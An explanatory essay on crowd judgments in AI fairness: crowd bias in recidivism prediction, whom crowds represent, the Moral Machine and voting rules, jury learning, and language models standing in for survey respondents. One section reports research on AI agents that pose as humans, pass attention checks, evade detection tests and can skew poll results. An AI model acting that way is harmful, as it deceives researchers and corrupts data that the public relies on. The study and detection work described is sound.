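Crowd workers grow up in the same society as everyone else, so they may share the prejudices that developers want them to detect. The best-known evidence comes from *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), in which 400 Mechanical Turk workers predicted whether Broward County defendants would reoffend. Each worker read 50 short descriptions and was right 62% of the time on average. Pooling the answers about each defendant raised accuracy to 67%, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

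Pooling the workers' predictions helped much less than it would have if their mistakes had been independent. Each of the 1,000 defendants received about 20 predictions. If 20 workers were each right 62% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right in about 86% of cases, counting ties as half right. The actual majority was right in only 67%, which suggests that workers tended to be wrong about the same defendants because the same few facts had misled them all.

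The workers' errors also showed the same racial pattern as COMPAS's. *Crowdsourcing with Fairness, Diversity and Budget Constraints* (Goel and Faltings, 2019) points out that the gap between the crowd's false positive rates for Black and white defendants was nearly as large as the program's. A false positive is a defendant wrongly expected to reoffend. The gap in false negative rates was also nearly as large, and hiding the defendant's race made little difference. In Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*, Dressel explained that Black Americans are more likely to have earlier convictions, so a worker who relies on the record partly reproduces the racial difference without seeing anyone's race.

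Unequal error rates don't by themselves prove prejudice. A judge who knew each person's exact risk of reoffending, and flagged everyone whose risk was above 50%, could still have different false positive rates for two groups. If half the people in a group of 100 have a 60% risk and half have a 20% risk, 60 people will not reoffend, and the judge will have flagged 20 of them, a false positive rate of 33%. If another group of 100 has 20 people with a 60% risk and 80 with a 20% risk, 72 will not reoffend, and the judge will have flagged 8 of them, or 11%. The judge applied the same threshold to everyone, but the first group's rate is higher because more of its members are high-risk.

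Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, and *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) examines how it affects people's judgments of an AI system's fairness. It could explain part of the gap in Broward County, where 57% of the Black defendants and 37% of the white defendants in Dressel and Farid's sample reoffended. But the records include only offences known to the authorities. If the police watch one group more closely, some of the difference in "risk" comes from policing, and a crowd that learns to predict the records will also learn the effects of that policing.

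Goel and Faltings propose a way to even out a crowd's errors across racial groups. The requester gives each worker some cases with known outcomes and estimates how often the worker is wrong about each group. An algorithm then sets each worker's share of new cases. The shares are chosen to maximize accuracy while keeping the gap between the groups' false positive rates small, staying within budget and not relying too heavily on any one worker. If one worker's false positive rates are 40% for Black defendants and 20% for white ones, and another's are the reverse, sending each of them half the cases produces a rate of 30% for both groups.

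The method doesn't require the requester to know each new defendant's race. But it balances prejudices against one another without removing them, and any single defendant still faces one worker's bias. It also needs known outcomes. A requester can find out whether a defendant reoffended, but no record shows whether using his juvenile convictions is fair, so the method can't select workers to judge fairness.

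Workers show a less obvious bias when they describe photographs. In *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) asked 223 workers in India and the United States to give ten labels for each portrait they saw. The 597 portraits showed people with neutral expressions, all wearing the same grey T-shirt against a white background. The American workers mentioned race, nationality or something similar in 62% of their descriptions of Asian women and 58% of those of Asian men, but in only 28% for white women and 39% for white men. Workers in India showed much the same pattern. Both groups seem to have treated being white as normal and therefore not worth mentioning.

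Bias in how an image tagger mentions race appears only across many photographs, because a label such as "Asian" is harmless on any one of them. A worker who checks the tagger one photograph at a time, as in the hospital example, will probably miss the bias, especially if she would have chosen the same labels. To find it, the developer has to count how often the tagger mentions race for each group, which software can do without a crowd.

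The length of the task affected the labels too. Workers usually mentioned race early and later added guesses about character or mood, and opinions such as "beautiful". By the tenth label, about half the descriptions contained at least one such guess or opinion. Otterbacher and colleagues suggest asking for fewer labels or for specific kinds of label. Asking for fewer would probably reduce the guesses about character more than the mentions of race.

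### Which tasks suited a crowd

Crowds did worst at predicting rare events. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment and got nearly the same result, with 64% accuracy for the workers and 65% for COMPAS. They then asked workers to predict which defendants would be arrested for a violent crime, and only 11% of the defendants were. COMPAS was right 89% of the time and the workers only 60%, although the researchers had repeatedly told them how low the rate was. Predicting that no defendant would be arrested would also have scored 89%. Workers scored 83% when they were told after each answer whether they had been right.

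More information didn't help the workers either. Using another set of records, Lin and colleagues gave them ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use. The half of the defendants whom the workers considered most dangerous included 58% of those who later returned to prison. Picking half at random would have identified 50%, and an established risk assessment tool identified 74%.

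Dressel and Farid disagreed that feedback had made their original test unrealistic. Dressel told Scientific American that people who make these predictions in real life have experience of criminal justice, which Mechanical Turk workers may lack. That is a fair defence of judges and probation officers, but it weakens the case for using an untrained crowd. Developers shouldn't ask crowd workers to estimate how often a system will cause harm, particularly when the harm is rare and the workers will never learn whether they were right.

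Crowds did better when a task called for ordinary knowledge and didn't depend on a precise number. Most workers saw that left-handedness doesn't belong in a model of reoffending, and people across the political spectrum largely agreed on which facts were fairer to use in bail decisions. Some workers foresaw that a system for inspecting factories could cost people their jobs and health insurance. A bank could reasonably ask a crowd to look for absurd inputs to its credit model, rank the rest by fairness, and suggest who might suffer from the model's mistakes. It shouldn't let the crowd's vote settle a close question, such as whether to use postcodes, because the answer might change if the workers talked to one another first.

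## Whom a crowd represents

A bank that asks a crowd about postcodes also needs to know whose views the answers reflect. Developers often use "diverse" and "representative" interchangeably to describe a crowd, and may treat either label as permission to act on its answers. A diverse group contains people who differ in ways that matter to the question. A statistically representative group has roughly the same mix of people as the population. Authorised representatives are people whom others have chosen to act for them and can hold to account. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin similarly distinguished resembling people from having their authority.

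### One property without the others

Suppose 9,000 of the bank's 10,000 customers were born in the country and the other 1,000 are immigrants, 200 from each of five countries. A developer who invites two people from each of the six countries of birth gets a diverse group of 12. But ten of the 12 are immigrants, who make up only a tenth of the customers.

If she instead draws 100 customers at random, about 90 will be native-born, and the sample's answers will give a fair estimate of what customers in general think. But the sample will probably contain only a few people from each of the other countries, too few to show whether the credit model treats, say, Brazilians badly.

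The customers could also elect three delegates, who might all be native-born retired accountants. These delegates would be neither diverse nor typical, but they are the only people in the example who could accept a rule on the customers' behalf. If they accepted a bad rule, the customers could replace them.

The diverse group is best for finding faults that one kind of person would miss, and the random sample is best for estimating how many customers hold a view. Only the delegates can consent on behalf of others. Developers can recruit a diverse crowd online and, with more effort, a roughly representative one, but recruiting more crowd workers does not give them the authority of delegates.

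Goel and Faltings use "diversity" in a much weaker sense. They note that people usually define it by workers' demographics, but because they designed their algorithm for a fixed set of workers, they call a crowd diverse if no worker is likely to receive more than a set share of the tasks. With a cap of 5%, twenty workers with the same demographics would count as diverse if each did 5% of the work.

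### What a random sample can miss

Even a perfectly random sample can leave out a small group. If a group makes up 1.5% of the population, each person drawn has a 98.5% chance of not belonging to it. The chance that a random sample of 90 contains none of its members is

0.985⁹⁰ ≈ 0.26.

A sample has about a 35% chance of including exactly one member of the group, and about three in five samples would include at most one. If the country had ten such groups, a sample of 90 would include members of all ten only about 5% of the time.

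A developer would need a random sample of 199 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group. But one person can't show how opinion varies within the group. A sample of 2,000 would include 30 members on average, and the estimate of the group's opinion would still have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

Combining traits uses up a sample even faster, as the earlier example with 240 combinations showed. A simpler scheme with two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and three income bands still has 120 combinations, more than a crowd of 90 can fill. A developer who wanted ten people in each would have to recruit 1,200.

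### Quotas and weights

A quota reserves places for people with a given trait. It keeps a group from being missing if the developer knows about the group and can find its members. Reserving ten of the 90 places for the group that makes up 1.5% of the population would make the crowd more diverse but less representative, since that group would hold 11% of the places.

Quotas for separate traits don't guarantee the right combinations. Suppose the developer wants 45 women and 45 men, with 30 of the 90 aged 50 or over. She could meet both quotas with 30 older men, 15 younger men and 45 younger women, but the crowd would include no older women.

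Weighting corrects proportions after people have answered. If people aged 50 or over make up a third of the population but only nine of the 90 workers, the developer can count each of their answers 3.33 times and each younger worker's 0.74 times, so that the older workers contribute a third of the total. This makes the result less precise, because so much depends on nine people. By the usual formula, the weighted answers of all 90 are about as informative as the unweighted answers of 56.

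Weighting can't help a group with no members in the sample, because there are no answers to weight. It also assumes that the members of a group who took part resemble those who didn't. Suppose 5% of older people do online tasks, and 30% of them object to the use of postcodes, compared with 60% of other older people. Overall, 58.5% of older people object, but the developer will get a figure of about 30% from her nine older workers, and weighting will only give this wrong figure more influence on the total.

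This problem is likely on crowd platforms, where people decide for themselves whether to sign up and which tasks to accept. Surveys of American workers on Mechanical Turk have generally found them younger, better educated and more liberal than the adult population. Their politics matter for questions like the bank's because Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that political views were linked to how people judged the fairness of bail algorithms. Paid annotators can also differ sharply from the public in ethnicity. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) tested a model on ratings of online comments from 11,262 people, of whom 424, or about 4%, were Hispanic, compared with about 19% of the United States population.

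Researchers narrow the crowd further when they screen for reliable workers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, a study of moral choices, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) accepted only Prolific workers with at least 50 earlier submissions and an approval rate of at least 98%. They recruited 82 people for the larger of their two experiments, and 52 of them answered at least half of the questions. Screening like this is sensible, but it favours experienced and patient workers, and there is no census data on how patient the population is.

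### The Moral Machine

A much bigger crowd doesn't solve the problem if people choose whether to take part. One example is the Moral Machine, an online survey about driverless cars that Rahwan and his colleagues launched in June 2016. Its users were unpaid volunteers, and many shared their results on social media. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Awad and colleagues put the number of participants at over 2.3 million.

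Each user saw 13 accidents in which a self-driving car's brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill one group of up to five characters and spare another. The user clicked on the outcome they thought the car should choose. The 20 possible characters included a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The researchers varied nine factors, such as the characters' age, sex, fitness, social status and number, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. These combine into about 26 million possible dilemmas, far too many for an ordinary survey, so the researchers needed a large crowd.

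Users most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which means that in a direct choice between the two, they spared the young about 75% of the time. They had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, fit people over less fit ones, and executives over homeless people.

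Preferences also varied by country. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and strongest in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America. People in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare high-status characters. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

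The crowd was far from representative. About a fifth of users (492,921 people) completed an optional survey about themselves, and most of them were men, had been to college, and were in their twenties or thirties. The demographics of the other users are unknown. The number of respondents per country in the cluster analysis ranged from 101 to 448,125. Countries where the site was popular therefore counted for much more than their share of the world's population when the researchers pooled the decisions to calculate "global" preferences.

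Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was self-selected and warn policymakers not to treat it as definitive evidence of what society prefers. They argue in its defense that representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been extremely hard to recruit and nearly impossible to test on nine factors at once. They also point out that the three clusters broadly match an established map of the world's cultures, that the results correlate with national statistics in plausible ways, and that the users probably resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who will be the first to buy driverless cars.

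The match with the cultural map is good evidence that people weren't clicking at random, but it can't rule out a bias that all countries share. If young college-educated men everywhere favour the young by ten points more than their compatriots do, the differences between countries will be right, but every country's preference for the young will be overstated. The point about early buyers is weaker still, because car makers already have reason to care what their customers want, and the purpose of asking society was to include the pedestrians those customers might hit.

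### When people can choose equal treatment

The format of the questions also shaped the results. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the site made people appear to want unequal treatment by forcing them to choose whom to kill. Users could not say that the car should treat both sides equally, as Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* explains. When Bigman and Gray added that option in several studies, people overwhelmingly chose it, and wanted cars to ignore sex, age and status.

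An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose 80% of people think a car should ignore the sex of the people it might hit, and 20% think it should spare women. If the survey forces a choice between a man and a woman, the 20% spare the woman, and so do 60% of the others, perhaps out of habit or politeness. The woman then survives in 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68% of the answers, which looks like strong public support for sparing women, even though 80% of people think the car should ignore sex.

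Bigman and Gray's wording may also have influenced people's answers. The Moral Machine's designers replied that "equality" is an attractive word to put beside an unattractive alternative. In Bigman and Gray's second study, which used less favourable wording, the share of people choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The exact level of support for equal treatment is therefore uncertain, but a survey that leaves out the option can't measure it.

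The distinction matters for policy. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving proposed prohibiting cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues thought this clearly clashed with the public's wish to spare the young, and warned of a backlash the first time a car killed a child in such a dilemma. If Bigman and Gray are right, the commission may have been closer to public opinion than the largest survey on the subject. But "equal treatment" doesn't fully specify what a car should do. A car that must hit either a man or a woman could choose at random or stay on course, and people might accept one method and reject the other.

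### Turning the answers into a voting rule

Three Moral Machine researchers, including Rahwan, also helped design a system that would use the experiment's data to make decisions. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposed the system before the experiment's main results appeared. It called the users "voters", although the website had only asked people what a car should do. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out this change of purpose, since Awad had described the original experiment as purely descriptive.

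The first of the system's four steps is to collect people's choices between pairs of outcomes. Noothigattu and colleagues had 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

The second step is to build a model of each person. The researchers describe an outcome with 23 numbers, which record how many victims there are of each kind, how many in total, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally. The model gives the person a weight for each number, and the weighted sum is that person's score for the outcome. If β is the list of weights, the probability that the person prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

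Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the two scores are equal the probability is 50%, and when *x* scores one point higher it is about 84%. A computer finds the weights that make the person's actual answers most likely.

In the third step, the researchers average the weights of all 1.3 million people in advance, because a car with failing brakes has no time to run each person's model. In the last step, the car uses the average weights to score each available outcome and picks the highest-scoring one. The researchers would use the system only if the car could find no way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't already settle it.

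This method appears to avoid the usual arguments about voting rules. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that many common rules, including the Borda count, would all accept the top-scoring outcome in their model. A single set of scores also can't produce a Condorcet cycle. However, the model treats society as one average person whose answers vary at random, which removes real disagreement between groups before any vote takes place.

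To test how much the averaging step lost, the researchers compared the system's choices in 3,000 simulated dilemmas with the results of a Borda count based on the individual models. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. The average is therefore a good summary of the individual models, but the test doesn't show that the models describe the people accurately.

There is reason to doubt that the models capture individual users' preferences, because a typical user gave only 14 answers and each model had 23 weights to estimate. Noothigattu and colleagues also simulated voters with known preferences and only ten weights each. Models built from 30 comparisons per voter led to the right collective choice 84.3% of the time, and models built from 100 did so 92.4% of the time. They acknowledge the shortage of data and point to later work that improves each model by using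 information from the others. They also concede that people may object to a system that considers sex and profession when deciding who dies.

### What a minority gets from an average

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging affects a minority. They imagined a population of two groups, with identical views within each group, and asked how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree.

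Suppose 70% of people care only about how many lives the car saves, and 30% care only about sparing those who cross legally. The average gives lives a weight of 0.7 and legality a weight of 0.3. When the two groups disagree, the minority wins only if the difference in legality is more than 7/3 times the difference in lives, with both measured on comparable scales. If both vary equally and independently across dilemmas, the minority wins about 26% of disputes, slightly less than its 30% share.

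With averaging, the minority's shortfall grows as the groups disagree about more dilemmas. In the example, they disagree about half. If they disagreed about five in six, the same 30% minority would win only about 13% of the disputes.

People can also exaggerate. The majority in the example could pretend to have a mild preference for sparing people who cross illegally, and report a weight of 0.90 for lives and −0.43 for legality. The average weight on legality would then be 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or almost zero, and the majority would win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence in this way. They also prove that the majority wins every dispute in any pure-strategy equilibrium, in which each group gives one definite answer and neither could gain by changing it. If the groups are nearly equal in size and hold almost opposite views,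 no such equilibrium exists, and at least one group always has a reason to change its answer.

Probably few Moral Machine users exaggerated their answers in this way. The site did show people how their priorities compared with the average user's, which would help anyone who wanted to pull the average in some direction. But one person in 1.3 million could hardly move it, and no actual car's behaviour depended on the result. Exaggeration would be a more serious risk if a regulator announced that it would adopt the average and motoring organisations started telling their members how to answer.

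The problem arises even when everyone answers honestly. But "tyranny" is a harsh word for a method that gives a 30% minority 26% of the disputes, when a simple majority vote on each dilemma would give it none. A better objection is that averaging looks like a compromise, and a minority can't tell from the published weights how few disputes it will win.

Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. The first takes the median of each weight instead of the mean. This removes a single person's incentive to exaggerate, but with two uniform groups the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. The second is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lottery and follows that person's preferences. The 30% minority then has a 30% chance of getting its way, and nobody gains by lying, since anyone's stated preferences might become the rule. But this method ignores everyone except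 the winner, and critics think it leaves too much to luck. If a new lottery were held for each accident, pedestrians also couldn't predict what any car would do. Feffer and colleagues conclude that no formula will reconcile conflicting values by itself and that people also need ways to discuss them.

### People who change their answers

Each of these methods assumes that people have settled preferences. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking the same people, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six of these pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled so that people were less likely to notice the repeats.

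Some choices were easy. Almost everyone gave the kidney to the patient who would gain more years of life, had more people to care for and had waited longer, and almost nobody changed their mind. One of the harder pairs had these details:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work afterwards | 10 | 30 |
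| Weight | Normal | Overweight |

When people chose between patient A and patient B, 63% of the choices went to patient A. On this pair and two other controversial ones, people departed from their own most common answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 people in the larger study gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair. Boerstler and colleagues compared each answer with the person's most common one, which makes the instability look smaller than it would in an ordinary repeat survey. Based on the distribution of answers for patients A and B, someone asked to choose between them on two occasions would have given different answers about a fifth of the time.

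People probably changed their answers because they found the decision close, not because they were careless. They took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair. They were also less consistent when the two patients scored nearly the same under the weights that the researchers had inferred from their other answers.

Inconsistent answers may matter less in a large crowd. Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the inconsistency to cancel out when they combined many people's answers. If 63% of people really favour patient A, and everyone gives the opposite of their real view 14% of the time, then 0.63 × 0.86 + 0.37 × 0.14, or about 59%, of the answers will favour A, which is a smaller majority but still a majority. Boerstler and colleagues didn't measure whether the group's overall verdict changed between sessions, so nobody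 knows whether the errors balance this evenly in practice.

Unstable answers are a bigger problem when a developer models individuals or uses a small crowd. A developer who models a person from 14 answers could easily mistake two uncertain answers for a moral principle. In the hospital test described earlier, nine workers judged each photograph, so two workers changing their answers the next day could reverse a five-to-four verdict. A developer could ask each worker the most contested questions twice, some days apart, and report how many changed their minds. If many did, that would suggest that people need more information or discussion before anyone treats their answers as a decision.

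### Choosing the jury openly

Majority votes and averages count the judgements of whoever happened to take part, so the choice of whose judgement counts is never stated. Gordon and colleagues designed "jury learning" to make developers state that choice. They applied it to detecting toxic comments, a task on which people disagree so often that no classifier can satisfy everyone.

The developer starts with a large set of comments that many people have rated, along with information about the raters. A model learns to predict how each rater would rate a new comment. The developer then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example by giving six seats to women and three to Black people. The software draws raters who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this many times and reports a typical verdict, along with how the predicted jurors disagreed. It can also find the smallest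 change to the jury that would reverse the verdict, which shows how much the choice of jurors mattered.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. In the original data, 74% of the raters were white, so a typical jury of 12 drawn from them would have had about three non-white members, whereas the moderators' juries had about nine. With these juries, the software produced classifications that differed from those of a standard classifier in 14% of cases.

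A crowd recruited by demographic traits alone may have the right number of women or conservatives but still contain the wrong mix of opinions, because people in the same group often disagree. In the experiment, a standard classifier missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.90 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The error fell to 0.81 when the model was given only raters' group memberships, and to 0.61 when it could also learn from each person's earlier ratings. Most of the improvement therefore came from information about individuals.

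The moderators deliberately chose juries that were diverse but not statistically representative. Most wanted extra seats for the groups that the comments attacked. There is a good argument for this, since those people have the most to lose from a bad decision, but someone else could reasonably prefer a jury that mirrors the population. Jury learning makes this disagreement about who deserves influence visible, but it provides no way to decide who should settle it. A developer who disliked a verdict could keep adjusting the seats until she got a different one. Publishing the jury's composition before the test would make this harder.

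The jurors also do not authorise anything. Jurors in a court hear the evidence, argue and can refuse to convict, but these people only rated some comments. If the software predicts that a Black woman who once rated comments would find a new one harmless, it counts that prediction as her vote without asking her, and she has no way to find out that she was on the jury.

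## Language models in place of crowd workers

Jury learning counts votes predicted by software that learns from people's ratings. Some paid workers now have a chatbot write their answers without telling the requester, and some researchers put their questions to a language model instead of to workers. Both practices tie the answers less closely to people than jury learning does.

### Workers who answer with a chatbot

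Seven months after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33–46% of the Mechanical Turk workers in their study had used language models to summarise abstracts. They based the estimate on keystroke patterns and signs of machine-written text. Chatbots are good at summarising, so the rate may have been much lower on other tasks.

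These workers still had to take the survey themselves. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completed surveys without a human, keeping its answers consistent with an invented age, income and education. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks in 6,000 trials. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human. He also showed that someone could instruct such an agent to push a poll's results in a chosen direction. For example, the vendor of an image tagger might use agents to rate its tags highly.

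Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that passing one survey's checks is much easier than going undetected on a platform that verifies identities and tracks each account's behaviour over time. They also accused Westwood of confusing autonomous agents with people who ask a chatbot for help. One coauthor works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their letter. Later evidence nevertheless supports them, at least on Prolific.

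Some of that evidence comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests caught almost no agents, and others wrongly flagged many of the people. The researchers kept the five best and counted a respondent as suspect if they failed any of them. By this measure, 2.4% of the people tested in person were suspect, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk.

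If the five tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged 2.4% of real people, agents made up about 4% of the Prolific sample and 40% of the Mechanical Turk sample. These figures may be too high, because a person who pastes in text can also fail the tests. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people buying and selling Mechanical Turk accounts, and quotes a researcher who traced much bot-like data to people with poor English. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026, so a developer starting now would need another platform.

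One expert who knew the tests built an agent that Zhang and colleagues never detected. It cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, which would deter anyone doing surveys for the money but not a vendor with a contract at stake.

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all regular ChatGPT users, with the 712,930 submissions those workers had made. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those AI-assisted submissions. The researchers couldn't see whether workers used other chatbots, so the true rate for these workers may be higher.

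This is stronger evidence than estimates based on suspicious behaviour. For example, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (the LLM Pollution paper) reports that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, but people also copy text for reasons other than using a language model. At a rate of 1%, the hospital's crowd of 90 would include about one person who had used ChatGPT.

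The platforms' defences are still weak. Requesters paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions. Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that 60 submissions with a payment decision had broken a ban on AI, and requesters paid for all of them. About half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other short answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't screen. The hospital test asks mainly for such answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that countermeasures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but didn't necessarily improve the data.

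AI-written answers could particularly distort a crowd's verdict on AI. Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Respondents suspected of using AI gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for the rest. Removing the suspected respondents brought the Mechanical Turk average close to that of people tested in person. However, workers who use chatbots may sincerely think it acceptable, so removing them may also remove a real opinion.

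### How a model answers for someone

Synthetic respondents are language models prompted to answer as members of the public would. To find out whether people think a bank may use postcodes, a researcher could write a prompt that describes a person, such as a retired 67-year-old woman who lives in a small town and votes conservative, and then asks the question and lists the possible answers. The model chooses an answer or gives a probability for each. The researcher repeats this with hundreds of descriptions and combines the results.

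If *b* stands for a description, the estimated share of people who object is the sum, over all descriptions, of

P(objects | *b*) × P(*b*).

The model estimates the chance that a person who fits a given description would object, and a census or survey gives the share of the population who fit it. For example, if people aged 50 or over are a third of the population, and the model gives them a 40% chance of objecting and everyone else a 60% chance, the estimated share of the population that would object is ⅓ × 40% + ⅔ × 60%, or about 53%. Accurate census figures don't correct errors in the model's percentages.

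A researcher can also give the model much more information about a real person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built an AI interviewer that asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. To simulate one of them, the researchers put that person's transcript in the prompt and told the model to imitate them. They have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model.

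They scored the simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They removed questions that overlapped substantively with the interview. The participants also answered the questions twice, two weeks apart, because nobody should expect a model to match people better than they match themselves. The last column of this table divides each score by the participants' own consistency:

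| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The last column makes simulation look better than it is. The 2024 version reported a relative score of 85%, which other papers still cite, including *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), which uses simulated adults to evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. But predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75%. The interview closes about half of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency, and adding survey answers closes about two-thirds. Both are real improvements, whereas a demographic profile adds almost nothing.

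### Tests on unfamiliar questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared this "digital twin" with the same person in 19 new studies covering 164 outcomes. The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20. The twins scored 0.748 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1, about the same as models given only demographic facts (0.746) and barely better than a model given no information about the person (0.734).

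Park and colleagues used a newer model, which may explain part of the difference. But Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. A more likely reason is that Park's interviews and questions covered similar topics. Even after the researchers had removed duplicates, the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. The situation of a developer testing a new algorithm is closer to Peng's.

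The twins estimated the average answer to a question about as well as a survey of ten people would. Because the twins share the same biases, a developer would gain very little by using 10,000 of them instead of 100.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, compared four language models with simple statistical methods, including a lookup table of how people with the same demographic traits usually answer. No model beat the best of these methods at predicting individuals' answers. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate, and the larger models were no more reliable.

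Results from commercial surveys are better. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that in 57 surveys about personal-care products, simulated consumers ranked the products by appeal at about 90% of the reliability that people show when retested. Ranking products is easier than predicting one person's answer, because errors in individual answers can cancel out.

### Why the first results looked so good

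Interest in the method began with *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), which called its simulated people "silicon samples". The researchers described real participants in American election surveys to GPT-3, an early language model, and had it complete the sentence "In 2016, I voted for". Donald Trump received 43.2% of the simulated vote, compared with 47.7% among the real participants. The model's choice matched the participant's own vote for 87% of individuals.

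However, the descriptions included each person's party and ideology. The model correctly predicted the votes of 97% of strong partisans, which are easy to guess from their party, but only 62% of independents. For the 2020 election, its accuracy for independents was 53%, close to chance. Few people's views on whether a bank may use postcodes follow a party line, so the model may predict most of the public's answers to this question about as poorly as it predicted independents' votes.

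### Too little variety within groups

Synthetic respondents in the same group tend to give similar answers. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This is partly because language models' training rewards the most likely text, which discourages the less common answers that some members of a group give (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024, *Large language models that replace human participants*).

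This could hide the objections that a developer hopes a diverse crowd will raise. In the hospital example, workers aged 50 or over objected to the tags in 12% of their judgements on women's photographs. If a model always gave the most likely answer for such a person, it would produce no objections for this group, and the developer would never see why some workers objected.

Language models exaggerate the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues found that Americans' political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in models' answers. Suppose two equal groups answer a yes-or-no question. If 56% of one group and 44% of the other say yes, group membership explains about 1.5% of the variation. For it to explain 67%, the split would have to be about 91% to 9%. A bank relying on the simulation would conclude that its customers'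 politics strongly predicted their trust in it, when the two are only weakly related.

More information about each person reduces these errors. When Park and colleagues used only demographic profiles, simulated answers had 70% of the spread of real answers. Using interviews and survey answers together raised this to 87% and roughly halved seven of the eight distortions they measured, but eliminated none. The eighth, a tendency to play economic games more rationally than people do, didn't improve.

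But collecting this material requires real participants. Park and colleagues paid 1,052 people $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 in total. The hospital could pay its 90 workers €2 each to answer directly. Interviews make financial sense only if researchers reuse the simulations for many questions.

### Groups as outsiders see them

Wang and colleagues also tested whether models portray groups the way members of those groups portray themselves. They recruited 3,200 people and compared four models' answers with answers from group members and from outsiders imitating them. This let them check, for example, whether a model prompted to be a person with impaired vision wrote more like people with impaired vision or like outsiders imitating them.

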